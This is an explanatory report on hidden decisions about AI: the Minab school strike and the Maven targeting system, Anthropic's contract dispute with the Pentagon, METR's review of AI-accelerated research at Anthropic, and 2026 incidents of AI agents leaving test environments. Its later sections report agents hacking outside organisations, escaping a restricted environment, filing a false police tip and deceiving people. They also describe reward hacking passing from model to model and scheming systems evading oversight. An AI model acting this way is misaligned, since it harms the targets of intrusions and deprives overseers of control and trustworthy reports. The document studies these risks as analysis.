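The school stood next to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces, and its building had once belonged to the base. Walls and separate entrances seem to have cut it off from the base by 2017. A satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* documents that the school also appeared on Google Maps and had run a website for years. Yet US databases still listed the whole compound as a military site.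 An analyst had noticed changes there in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database.

A no-strike list is a hard limit, like those on trading software, but it works only if the records behind it are accurate. In Minab, nobody had corrected the record from which planners would have learned not to strike the building.

Maven's contribution is harder to determine. In March, officials told *The New York Times* that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported much the same, citing former military officials and others familiar with the campaign. By September, officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished review had told Bloomberg that overreliance on Maven was one of three failures, along with bad intelligence and old imagery. Staff had entered the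 site into Maven with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Some users had expected the software to flag stale records or contradictions, though it is unclear why. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. Some people let the record go out of date, and others trusted a program to detect that. The US military has made worse mistakes without AI, as in 1991, when it bombed a shelter in Iraq and killed more than 400 civilians. Planners who spent days compiling a list by hand from the same database might also have included the school. They would have had more time to look at a recent photograph, but nobody can know whether they would have.

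The Pentagon had also cut the staff whose job was to prevent such mistakes. Centcom's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from any of the department's civilian-harm teams reviewed the Minab site before the strike. The Intercept (2026) reports that the Pentagon's civilian protection centre went from 40 staff to nine during 2025. The department's watchdog has since warned that the department "may not comply" with its civilian-harm policy, which federal law requires it to have (The Intercept, 2026).

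These cuts probably mattered more than any single approval, because they reduced the checking of every later target. They had no identifiable victim when the Pentagon made them, so anyone objecting in 2025 could have said only that a mistake had become more likely.

Some of the remedies involve more software. After the strike, Palantir added features to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. Someone familiar with the work says these features have already caught some anomalies. The Pentagon is also developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments of civilian harm. Adding software may well be sensible, since a program could compare every target with an online map without fatigue. But it would also give staff a better reason to leave the checking to Maven.

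### What the audience learned

The strike drew public attention to Maven's role in targeting within days. On 4 March NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported* (2026) used commercial images to suggest that the US had relied on outdated information. President Trump told reporters on 7 March that the strike was "done by Iran". According to ProPublica, the research group Bellingcat said the next day that it had authenticated a video of a Tomahawk, a missile Iran does not have, hitting next to the school.

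An American official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck. Within a week, the first two stages of its damage assessment indicated that the United States was responsible. But in July, Cohen reported in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that leaders had still not ordered the third stage, a standard review of the intelligence.

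On 12 March, 121 members of the House of Representatives wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, asking, among other things, what part Maven and other AI tools had played in identifying the site. The Pentagon replied that Centcom had appointed an investigating officer from outside its own chain of command and would share the results when the investigation was complete. A later letter published by the Office of Representative Crow (2026) quotes this reply.

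On 13 July, more than two dozen senators asked for the findings within a week, along with a plan to prevent another such strike. A Pentagon official told Reuters that the investigation was "ongoing" and that there were no updates (Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). On 8 October, House members sent new questions and asked for answers by 26 October. They wanted to know when the public would see an unclassified version of the findings.

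A week later Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, although it had been nearly finished for months. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relays the story. As of early December the Pentagon does not appear to have released the report.

In September the United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran published its finding that there were "reasonable grounds" to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, both in Minab and in a strike on the city of Lamerd the same day (Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026)). The mission said the school was "clearly identifiable". The State Department said it did not consider the mission's report credible, and Centcom denies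 responsibility for the Lamerd strike.

So the public knew about the strike and the names of victims, but had little leverage. Parents in Minab cannot vote in American elections. The Democrats who signed most of the letters have no majority in either house, so they cannot compel an answer, at least until a new Congress takes office in January 2027. Nearly everything the public knows about Maven's part in the strike comes from officials who spoke to journalists anonymously.

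Mistakes that cause no visible damage are easier to miss. Torpey describes a separate case in which an analyst in US special operations used a chatbot that wrongly indicated that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran. American forces came close to boarding the ship. A false report that could start a conflict between nuclear powers is arguably a bigger worry for keeping control of AI than a stale database entry. But nobody died, and the public would not have heard about the case if insiders had kept quiet.

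### Anthropic's terms

Among developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, Anthropic was the first to put its models, called Claude, on the Pentagon's classified networks. The Pentagon had accepted terms that restricted the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous lethal weapons, which would choose and attack targets without a person's approval. According to CSIS, when the two sides renegotiated a July 2025 contract, the Pentagon wanted to remove those restrictions and permit "any lawful use", but Anthropic refused.

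The argument for the Pentagon's position is that elected politicians make the laws that govern the armed forces, and a supplier should not add its own rules. An officer planning an operation also needs to know that a tool will work, whatever its maker thinks of the war. The argument for Anthropic's position is that today's models are too unreliable to make lethal decisions alone, and that requiring uses to be "lawful" offers little protection where the law predates such models. For instance, legislators who let officials buy scattered records about people may not have anticipated software that can assemble those records into a profile of every citizen.

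The Pentagon responded by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which requires defense contractors to remove Claude from products they use in Pentagon work. Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months.

Anthropic went to court over the government's two parallel designations, which were issued under different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one of them unconstitutionally punished the company for its speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority agreed with the government that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (*Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, The Next Web, October 2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply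 Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a note by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

### Can a supplier stand in for the public?

Unlike the public, a supplier knows roughly what the military wants its product for and can refuse to sell it. For a while Anthropic also had leverage, because the Pentagon had no other model ready on its classified networks. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, complained that he could not simply turn on a replacement.

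That leverage did not last. Michael promised that the Pentagon would "never again" depend on one model, and SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have all agreed to supply classified networks. Similarly, in 2018, Google's employees forced their company out of Project Maven, and Palantir took over. One company's refusal delays the military, but stopping it would probably require every capable supplier to refuse. The appeals court's ruling makes such a joint refusal less likely, since other companies can now see how refusing might hurt them.

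Anthropic's terms probably would not have protected the school either, because Maven is not a fully autonomous weapon and people approved the targets. A supplier could write stricter terms, such as a minimum review for each target, but it would have trouble checking compliance on a classified network.

Letting the supplier decide also raises the question of who chose it to do so, since voters can't remove a company's executives. Someone who likes Anthropic's two restrictions might object if another company refused to supply missile defence.

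Contract terms for classified software rarely get public attention, but this dispute, along with reports that the military had used Claude in the capture of Venezuela's president, started what Albergotti calls a global debate about AI in war.

### What people think of autonomous weapons

Opinion polls suggest many people would insist on a human decision-maker in war, which experiments on loans, fines and parole can't test. In an Ipsos survey for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, published in 2021, 61% of adults across 28 countries opposed the use of lethal autonomous weapons. About two-thirds of the opponents said such weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill. This is a direct demand for a human decision-maker, though the survey's sponsor campaigns for a ban on these weapons.

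The demand weakens when people feel threatened. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, ran two survey experiments with Americans for *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016). Participants became significantly more supportive of developing autonomous weapons when they read that other countries or armed groups were doing so. An arms race would create that condition. Both studies are also several years old and concern weapons that act alone. People who oppose such weapons might be content with Maven, because a person approves each target.

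Governments have been slow to respond. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of talks, a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to begin drafting rules on autonomous weapons. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), in The Science Diplomat, reports that experts have two years to produce a text and that delegates left open whether it will be binding. The United States had wanted a five-year process leading to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The EU's AI Act excludes military systems.

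The rules could also miss software like Maven. If they define an autonomous weapon as one that attacks without human approval, an army can comply by having a person give final approval, however little that person can check.

### The case for secrecy

Armed forces have good reasons to hide some of this. An enemy who saw the target list would move the targets. An enemy who knew which objects Maven tends to misidentify could build decoys or paint its launchers to exploit those errors. Publishing the names of the 179 data sources would reveal to Iran which of its communications the United States can intercept. Democracies don't hold public votes before strikes, and few people think they should.

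These reasons are much weaker once a strike is over. Iran knows where the school stood, and anyone can buy satellite images of the site. The senators asked only for an unclassified account. If Bloomberg's sources are right that officials timed the report around an election, military security doesn't explain the delay. Some details may need to stay secret, such as how the United States gathers intelligence in southern Iran, but the Pentagon could leave them out.

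Silence about the error makes it harder to prevent others, as well as to assign blame. The same databases may still label other schools and clinics as military sites, and allies that use their own versions of Maven could check their databases if they knew exactly what went wrong. Chatham House argues that armies have their own interest in rules against overreliance on AI, because errors lead them to hit the wrong targets. That interest is limited, because an army that hits a school wastes a missile, while the families bear nearly all of the loss.

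Members of Congress on the relevant committees and the Pentagon's watchdog can see classified material, so they could provide some oversight without publishing a target list. They could ask how many of Maven's 28 February recommendations human reviewers rejected. A rejection rate close to zero would be a warning sign, though it could also mean that the recommendations were good. To test whether reviewers catch errors, the Pentagon could add some known mistakes to the list in an exercise, such as a hospital with an old military label, and count how many they reject. It could publish that number without revealing where any target is.

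## AI research inside AI companies

Frontier AI companies develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. When one of them lets a new model choose its next experiments, outsiders see nothing, and the public may not even know that the model exists. The missile strike in Minab, by contrast, left a ruined school that anyone could see in satellite images. If people ever lose control of an AI system, it will probably be one of these companies' systems, so their research matters more to the argument about hidden decisions than supplier contracts or cooling plants do.

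### What the models decide, and what people decide about them

A company builds a model by training it on vast amounts of data and then rewarding it for good answers to set tasks. Researchers run many smaller experiments along the way to find out which data, designs and rewards work best. AI systems increasingly make decisions in this work that researchers used to make:

- which experiment to run next, and what to conclude from it
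- how to write the code that trains and tests models, and whether new code is good enough to use
- which examples go into the training data, and which answers earn a reward

People still make decisions about the systems, usually without any outsider knowing:

- whether employees may use a model that the company has not released
- whether to start a large training run
- whether to relax a safeguard, for instance by giving an agent wider permissions or skipping a review

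Anthropic wrote in an August 2026 risk report that Claude produces a "large majority" of the code added to the company's production software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In the second quarter of 2026, its staff added eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, according to a company figure cited by Kwa (2026). If people spent the same total time reviewing code, each line would get an eighth as much human review time. The real drop may be smaller because Anthropic has hired more engineers since 2024, but AI may also do much of the reviewing.

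A company could also let AI make more of the decisions about which experiments to run. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd from Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The extrapolation may be wrong, but computing power for experiments is expensive, so a company has a strong financial reason to let a model choose them once it wastes less computing power than a researcher does.

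A safeguard can also lapse without anyone deciding to relax it. Anthropic has filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on 133 million chats with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A blog post for security specialists, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), says the company had not noticed the gap earlier. Knight Capital's $2 million limit failed in much the same way.

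### How a flaw could pass from one model to the next

Internal deployment is a company's use of its own AI system for its own work, whether or not it ever releases the system. It bears on loss of control because the work includes building the next system. Suppose a model has picked up a bad habit in training, such as making a software test pass without fixing the fault that the test should catch:

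1. The company lets its researchers use the model before releasing it.
2. The researchers have the model write practice tasks for its successor, along with the programs that grade the answers.
3. Some of these programs reward work that only looks finished.
4. The successor learns to do whatever earns a reward, so it picks up the same habit. It is also more capable, which makes its shortcuts harder to spot.
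5. The first model helps to write and review the successor's safety tests, and these miss the habit as well.
6. The researchers start using the successor to build a third model.

By then, no one outside the company has seen either of the first two models. The company may not have released either one, and its staff may believe both passed their tests.

A flaw won't always spread like this. Researchers can check samples of the training data by hand or have an unrelated model grade the work. The company also has a commercial reason to find a flaw that makes a product worse, since it will annoy customers, but much less reason to look for one that raises test scores.

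Apollo Research, which tests AI models for signs of deception, described a more serious version of this danger in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025). A "scheming" system secretly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend, and a company might unknowingly use one to automate its research or even replace its safety researchers. The system could then gain access to more and more resources in the course of its normal work, without anyone detecting it. A second danger was that a company whose AI did its research might become so powerful that democratic institutions could no longer restrain it.

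Stix and colleagues expected companies to keep more of their best systems to themselves. AI researchers are scarce and expensive, so a system that can do their work may be worth more inside the company than on sale. A company that is ahead can use such a system to extend its lead, which gives it a reason not to reveal the system to rivals. Some systems might therefore never be used outside the company that built them.

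This was a warning about what could happen. The Apollo team acknowledged that outsiders knew very little about internal deployment, and that no public evidence showed whether companies used such systems with little scrutiny. They recommended that companies test for scheming before internal use, limit who can use the most advanced systems, set up a board to oversee these decisions, and share safety information with selected staff and government agencies. These are mostly forms of specialist oversight, and none requires the general public to know about a particular model.

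### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, provided much better evidence in November 2026. Anthropic had invited METR to examine whether AI was speeding up the company's research. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR, but gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models itself.

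Most of the team, though not all of it, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This applies to well-specified tasks, where a program or another model can grade the result. The main figures are all multiples of the earlier pace:

| METR's estimate | Multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Overall judgement | about 2 |
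| Values that would not have surprised METR | from 1.3 to 3 |
| Growth of a benchmark index since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other assumptions | from 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The index with other developers' models included | 1.4 |

The index combines a model's scores on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number. If it had been rising by 10 points a year, it would now be rising by 19. The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR got the wider range by changing its assumptions about how hard the tasks were, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. METR gave two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the recent rise look larger than it was, or Anthropic's models may be less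 tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, that guess implies that Anthropic would have been improving its models at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not the cause. It thought that factors other than AI had probably played a larger part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

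People still lead the most important work. METR understood that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the core of model training, but researchers described "signs of life" suggesting it might soon. METR also found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or computing power, holding Anthropic back, according to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

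Readers can't check most of this because the terms of the review let Anthropic remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of how quickly Anthropic's methods are improving, details of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts for future models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its broadest conclusions and disclose where a redaction mattered.

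Anthropic also cancelled one part of the review midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR had planned to check how the company divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, which would have helped show whether safety research was keeping up. METR also disclosed two limits on its own independence. It could lose access to companies in future because of its criticism of redactions, and one team member had received a job offer from Anthropic during discussions with the company. That person declined the offer, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed their work.

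### How much faster the researchers work

To double the pace of progress, AI has to speed up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, but she took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report. Her calculation has three steps:

1. Models improve because companies use more computing power to train them and because researchers find methods that get more out of it. Growth in computing power has not sped up, so better methods must account for the whole increase. If methods used to supply half of the growth, they must now improve three times as fast, since 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2. If they supplied two-thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra allows for uncertainty by using a range of 2 to 3.
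2. To find better methods, a company needs both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that progress in methods rises with the square root of labour. Progress that is 2 to 3 times as fast then takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so a company needs even more labour to keep up the new pace. Cotra's final estimate is about 10 times.

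A tenfold speedup is as if every researcher could fit ten days' work into one. It differs from having ten times as many researchers, who would get in each other's way. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff voted with emoji on how much the best internal model sped up their own work. The average was about 12 times, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

Cotra calls her estimate very uncertain, and changing the second step alone can alter it a good deal. If labour's weight were two-thirds instead of one-half, progress 2 to 3 times as fast would take only about 3 to 5 times as much labour. Other estimates have been lower still. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay from earlier in 2026, put the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 times. Kwa used the growth in code to calculate that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers'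 output, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

Even if the low figures are right, people have less time to check the work. A researcher who does a week's work in a day or two has probably not examined each result as closely as she used to. One researcher told METR that people once skipped experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that they now try far more ideas. This is good for research, but it also produces many more results and much more code that someone ought to check.

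### What Anthropic told the public in August

Anthropic published a risk report on 14 August and gave METR a fuller, private version. According to Brinsa, the public report described a considerable speed-up from AI that had not yet reached a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private report's figures that one of the main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

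The public statement was accurate as far as anyone can tell. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic lean towards thinking that progress had not yet doubled by mid-July. But readers of "less than a factor of 2" might easily imagine 1.3, which would have been much further from the point at which Anthropic's safety policy requires a response. METR said, in a passage quoted by Chan and Huamani for the Associated Press, that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic on the bigger issue, rating the catastrophic risk from the July models as low, but finds it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

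METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's public case in May, judging that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR objected to the sample size and the framing of the questions. By August the company's best tests of research ability had also become too easy for its models, so it had less evidence for keeping the risk rating at "low".

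In both cases, a specialist overseer found the weakness within about three months. A member of the public could not have calculated 1.97 from the August report alone.

### A threshold met in a securities filing

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to reach the threshold in Anthropic's policy. The first is a model that could replace all of the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" two years' worth of progress, at the old pace, in one year. For the second, it must also be plausible that automated research explains a substantial part of the increase, and likely that the trend will lead to even faster progress.

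Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and the documents that a US company files for this purpose must warn investors about risks. It revised its warning twice in 15 days:

- 26 October: Anthropic might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
- 2 November: This had already occurred in the past, and the company "may imminently meet" its threshold.
- 10 November: Anthropic had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. It had not based this on what it had observed in current models.

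On 9 November, the company had written in the safety documentation for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the whole research programme. The milestone, which the company itself had chosen as a warning sign, appeared in a document written for investors, and Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

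There is good reason to let expectations count, because benchmarks show an acceleration only after the research that caused it is finished, and a company that waits for them will act late. But outsiders can't check an expectation without seeing the forecasts behind it, and Anthropic redacted its forecasts from METR's report. The filing does not identify the future models or specify how much acceleration they will bring.

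Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. It plans to record critical development work and use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by employees and AI systems, an approach it calls "eyes on everything". It also plans to test more systematically whether its models have hidden or unwanted goals. Its policy contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them alone. The monitoring should help people trace a flaw to the model that introduced it. However, if the monitoring AI comes from the same line of models as the AI it monitors, it could have the same blind spots.

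### Models that only employees can use

Outsiders have only rough estimates of how far companies' internal models are ahead of those they sell. Mowshowitz compares Anthropic's earlier estimate of its acceleration, about 1.7 times, with the 1.9 times that METR estimated after adding recent internal models. The internal models make it much harder to believe that progress jumped once, when the first Mythos model appeared, and otherwise continued as before, which someone could argue from the released models alone.

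This comparison shows that the unreleased models make a difference, but it doesn't give the size of the lead in months. The lead also grows when research speeds up. If a company uses a model for three months before releasing it, and the pace of progress has doubled, its employees have what would once have been a six-month advantage. They also have far more computing power to run it on. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, puts the difference at "like 10,000x", which is clearly a loose figure.

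In August, Anthropic disclosed an internal system called Model 2 that it had no plans to release, The Next Web reports. The Apollo researchers predicted this kind of case, but one model is weak evidence of a trend. Companies also shelve models because they cost too much to run or because a better one is nearly ready.

Anthropic told METR the date when most of its employees could start using each internal model. If companies published that date whenever they released a model, anyone could calculate the delay between internal access and public release, and rivals would learn little about how to build the model.

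### Secrecy and public evidence

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up their research. The second reason concerns safety as well as self-interest. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry to slow down because AI that builds AI could "outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". If he is right, publishing a guide to faster research would be irresponsible. A detailed account of a company's internal systems could also help spies and thieves.

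Competition makes the companies more secretive and more willing to delegate to AI. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. On this reading, Anthropic will embed outside evaluators unilaterally but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. Each company can therefore have a reason to speed up even if it believes the race is dangerous.

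Cotra considers METR's report the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. If the acceleration compounds, she argues, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year. Whether it compounds depends largely on how much of it comes from AI, since extra hiring can't compound in the same way. METR puts AI's share at about 80%, but Cotra notes that Anthropic has redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. Without those reasons, a sceptic who thinks the true share is 30% can't show it, and neither can anyone who thinks METR is being too cautious. METR itself wrote that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

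Specialists may already have drawn wrong conclusions because they lacked evidence. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz was not surprised by METR's findings, because the companies had been warning for months that their research was accelerating. He has a point, but a company about to sell shares also has a reason to exaggerate its progress. Without the data, outsiders had to guess which of the company's statements to believe.

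The reasons for secrecy apply most strongly to methods. A rival could copy a new way of generating training data, but would gain much less from learning what share of Anthropic's computing power goes to safety. Forecasts are harder to classify, since a competitor might learn from them which line of research is worth the money. Only Anthropic and METR have seen both the evidence and the redactions, so nobody else can judge whether Anthropic removed too much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an earlier review of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. That review did not focus on how quickly the companies were improving their models, which is probably the more sensitive subject.

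Evidence can also go to people who can keep it confidential. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks members of Congress should read the full METR report. Congressional committees can see classified military material in a similar way. The public would still not see the evidence, but elected politicians could at least find out whether the published conclusions were justified.

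### Who could object

Research inside AI companies fails the four conditions more thoroughly than any of the earlier cases. People can know in general that AI is speeding up research, because the Associated Press reported it. But they almost never learn of a particular decision, such as letting Model 2 grade another model's answers, unless something goes wrong, as when agents got out of their test environments in 2026. Even then, they may learn what the agent did but not who gave it the permissions or why.

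There is also no identifiable victim. A blocked Uber driver could show a regulator the message that cut off her income, but if a company skips a safety review, it may slightly raise a risk that everyone shares, and nobody can point to any harm they have suffered.

Identifying the company that owns a model is easy, but tracing a result to an AI system is much harder. Anthropic's employees disagree about how much of their own progress comes from AI. If a third-generation model turns out to have a dangerous tendency, its developers may need to search years of training data and code to learn whether an earlier model introduced it, and an outsider couldn't even begin that search.

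Objectors also have little leverage. Customers can leave, but faster research gives them better products, and the other frontier companies are trying to automate their research too. Shareholders will not be able to outvote Anthropic's founders on most matters, because a company controlled by the seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the general vote, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can appoint a majority of the directors, so it could in principle restrain the founders, but the public has no say in who sits on it. Governments have more power, although that depends on the law and on what the companies must show them.

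It is also unclear whether people would demand that humans make the research decisions inside AI companies if they could see them being made. Few would probably mind a machine choosing the next experiment, just as few minded one adjusting the cooling in Google's data centers. They might object strongly to a machine writing the safety tests for its own successor. The absence of public pressure could therefore reflect a lack of interest as well as a lack of information.

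Publicity may come too late to be of much use. Ofqual could withdraw its formula within days because the teachers' grades were ready to replace it. But a company that found a flaw that three generations of models had inherited might have to return to the last model without the flaw and repeat months of training while its rivals carried on. By then it would also have used the flawed models to write much of the software needed for the repair.

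## AI agents that left their test environments in 2026, and the public response

Between May and September 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta hacked or tried to hack outside organisations, mostly while the companies were still training or testing them. The public doesn't normally see which safeguards a company chooses for an unfinished model. But when an agent gets into someone else's server, the owner may notice and complain. These incidents are therefore the best test so far of whether hidden research decisions escape public pressure permanently or only until something exposes them.

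### How long the incidents stayed hidden

Ortutay's Associated Press article *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) lists most of the incidents. Moody's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) adds the one involving the German-language wiki, and TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) gives the date of the September escape. The delay is the time from the first known day of an incident to the day the public could read about it.

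| Company | What its AI did | When | Public learned | Delay in days | Who brought it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Hacked three companies in a security test | May | 18 September | 110–140 | Google, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked |
| OpenAI | Took over an old German-language wiki | By 26 May | Early September | About 100 | Apparently not OpenAI |
| OpenAI (suspected) | Tried to hack Library and Archives Canada | 28 May and 9 June | 28 September | 123 and 111 | Transluce, a research group |
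| OpenAI | Entered Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | 24 September | 98 | Australia's prime minister |
| OpenAI | Attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models | About 7–13 July | 16 July | 9 | Hugging Face |
| Anthropic | Sent a false tip about a murder to a Philadelphia police website | 18 July | 9 October | 83 | Anthropic |
| OpenAI | Acted unexpectedly on websites of the SEC, the Census Bureau and the Education Department | Summer | 25 September | – | OpenAI and Transluce |
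| Anthropic | Hacked three organisations in security tests | – | 30 July | – | Anthropic, after searching its records |
| Meta | Hacked a company in a security test | – | 5 August | – | Meta |
| OpenAI | Reached the internet from a restricted training environment | 20 September | Late September | About 7 | OpenAI |

The delay for the Medicare portal was 98 days, which is also the median delay for the seven incidents with a known date.

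When a company discloses an incident late, it may have kept the incident quiet or not known about it. Anthropic found its three hacks by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, so it had probably missed them at the time. OpenAI seems to have known about the wiki long before the public did, according to Moody. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that the company had taken too long to reveal the Medicare incident. Missing an incident is arguably worse for control of AI than keeping it quiet, because a company can't restrain an agent whose actions it hasn't noticed.

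The true median is probably longer, since the table leaves out every incident that is still hidden. By late October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The OpenAI rows above name only seven, so OpenAI knows of far more cases than the public does. Some of the other organisations may have suffered nothing worth reporting, and some may prefer not to disclose that an agent got into their systems.

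Most of the known incidents did little damage. The Medicare portal held only combined figures on health spending and drug subsidies, and the Australian government said the agent had reached no personal information. The police website marked the false tip as spam. The attempts on the Canadian archive apparently failed. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the attack on Hugging Face "the most severe event we've seen". The archive and the health department might have wanted to check their own systems in June, when the evidence was fresh, even if a company could reasonably decide not to hold a press conference about the false tip.

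### How outsiders found out

Hugging Face, the victim of one intrusion, was the first company to come forward. On 16 July, according to IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, it disclosed that it had found and contained an AI agent in its systems with help from its own AI-based defences. Five days later, Hugging Face and OpenAI jointly attributed the intrusion to two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased. Two other leading AI companies then admitted that their models had hacked someone, Anthropic on 30 July and Meta on 5 August.

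Google confirmed its three hacks only on 18 September, 44 days after Meta's disclosure and after a newspaper had asked about them. The start-up Irregular had run the tests for Google, as it had for Anthropic and Meta.

Outsiders revealed the attack on Hugging Face, the Medicare incident and the attempts on the Canadian archive, and a reporter's questions led to Google's admission. Companies found other cases when an earlier disclosure prompted them to check their records. Reuters reports that OpenAI has been reviewing its models' activity since the Hugging Face incident, and that review found the visits to American government websites. Anthropic probably searched its test runs in response to OpenAI's admission, since it reported the results nine days later. Only the escape of 20 September seems to have become public within about a week without an outsider's help, and by then governments and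 reporters on three continents were asking OpenAI questions.

The victims were also better placed to object than Robodebt's victims. Hugging Face had security staff who could recognise an AI agent at work, and Albanese could discuss the portal with Altman by phone before announcing the breach. Yet even a capable victim may be unable to trace an agent to its owner. Transluce would "not confidently attribute" the Canadian attempts to OpenAI, saying only that the tactics resembled those of agents it had already linked to the company.

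Outside testers can cause such incidents too. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, reported that an agent it was testing had tried to deceive real people, including a volunteer who maintains public software. The institute had an obvious reason to disclose this, because it depends on companies' trust and asks them to be open.

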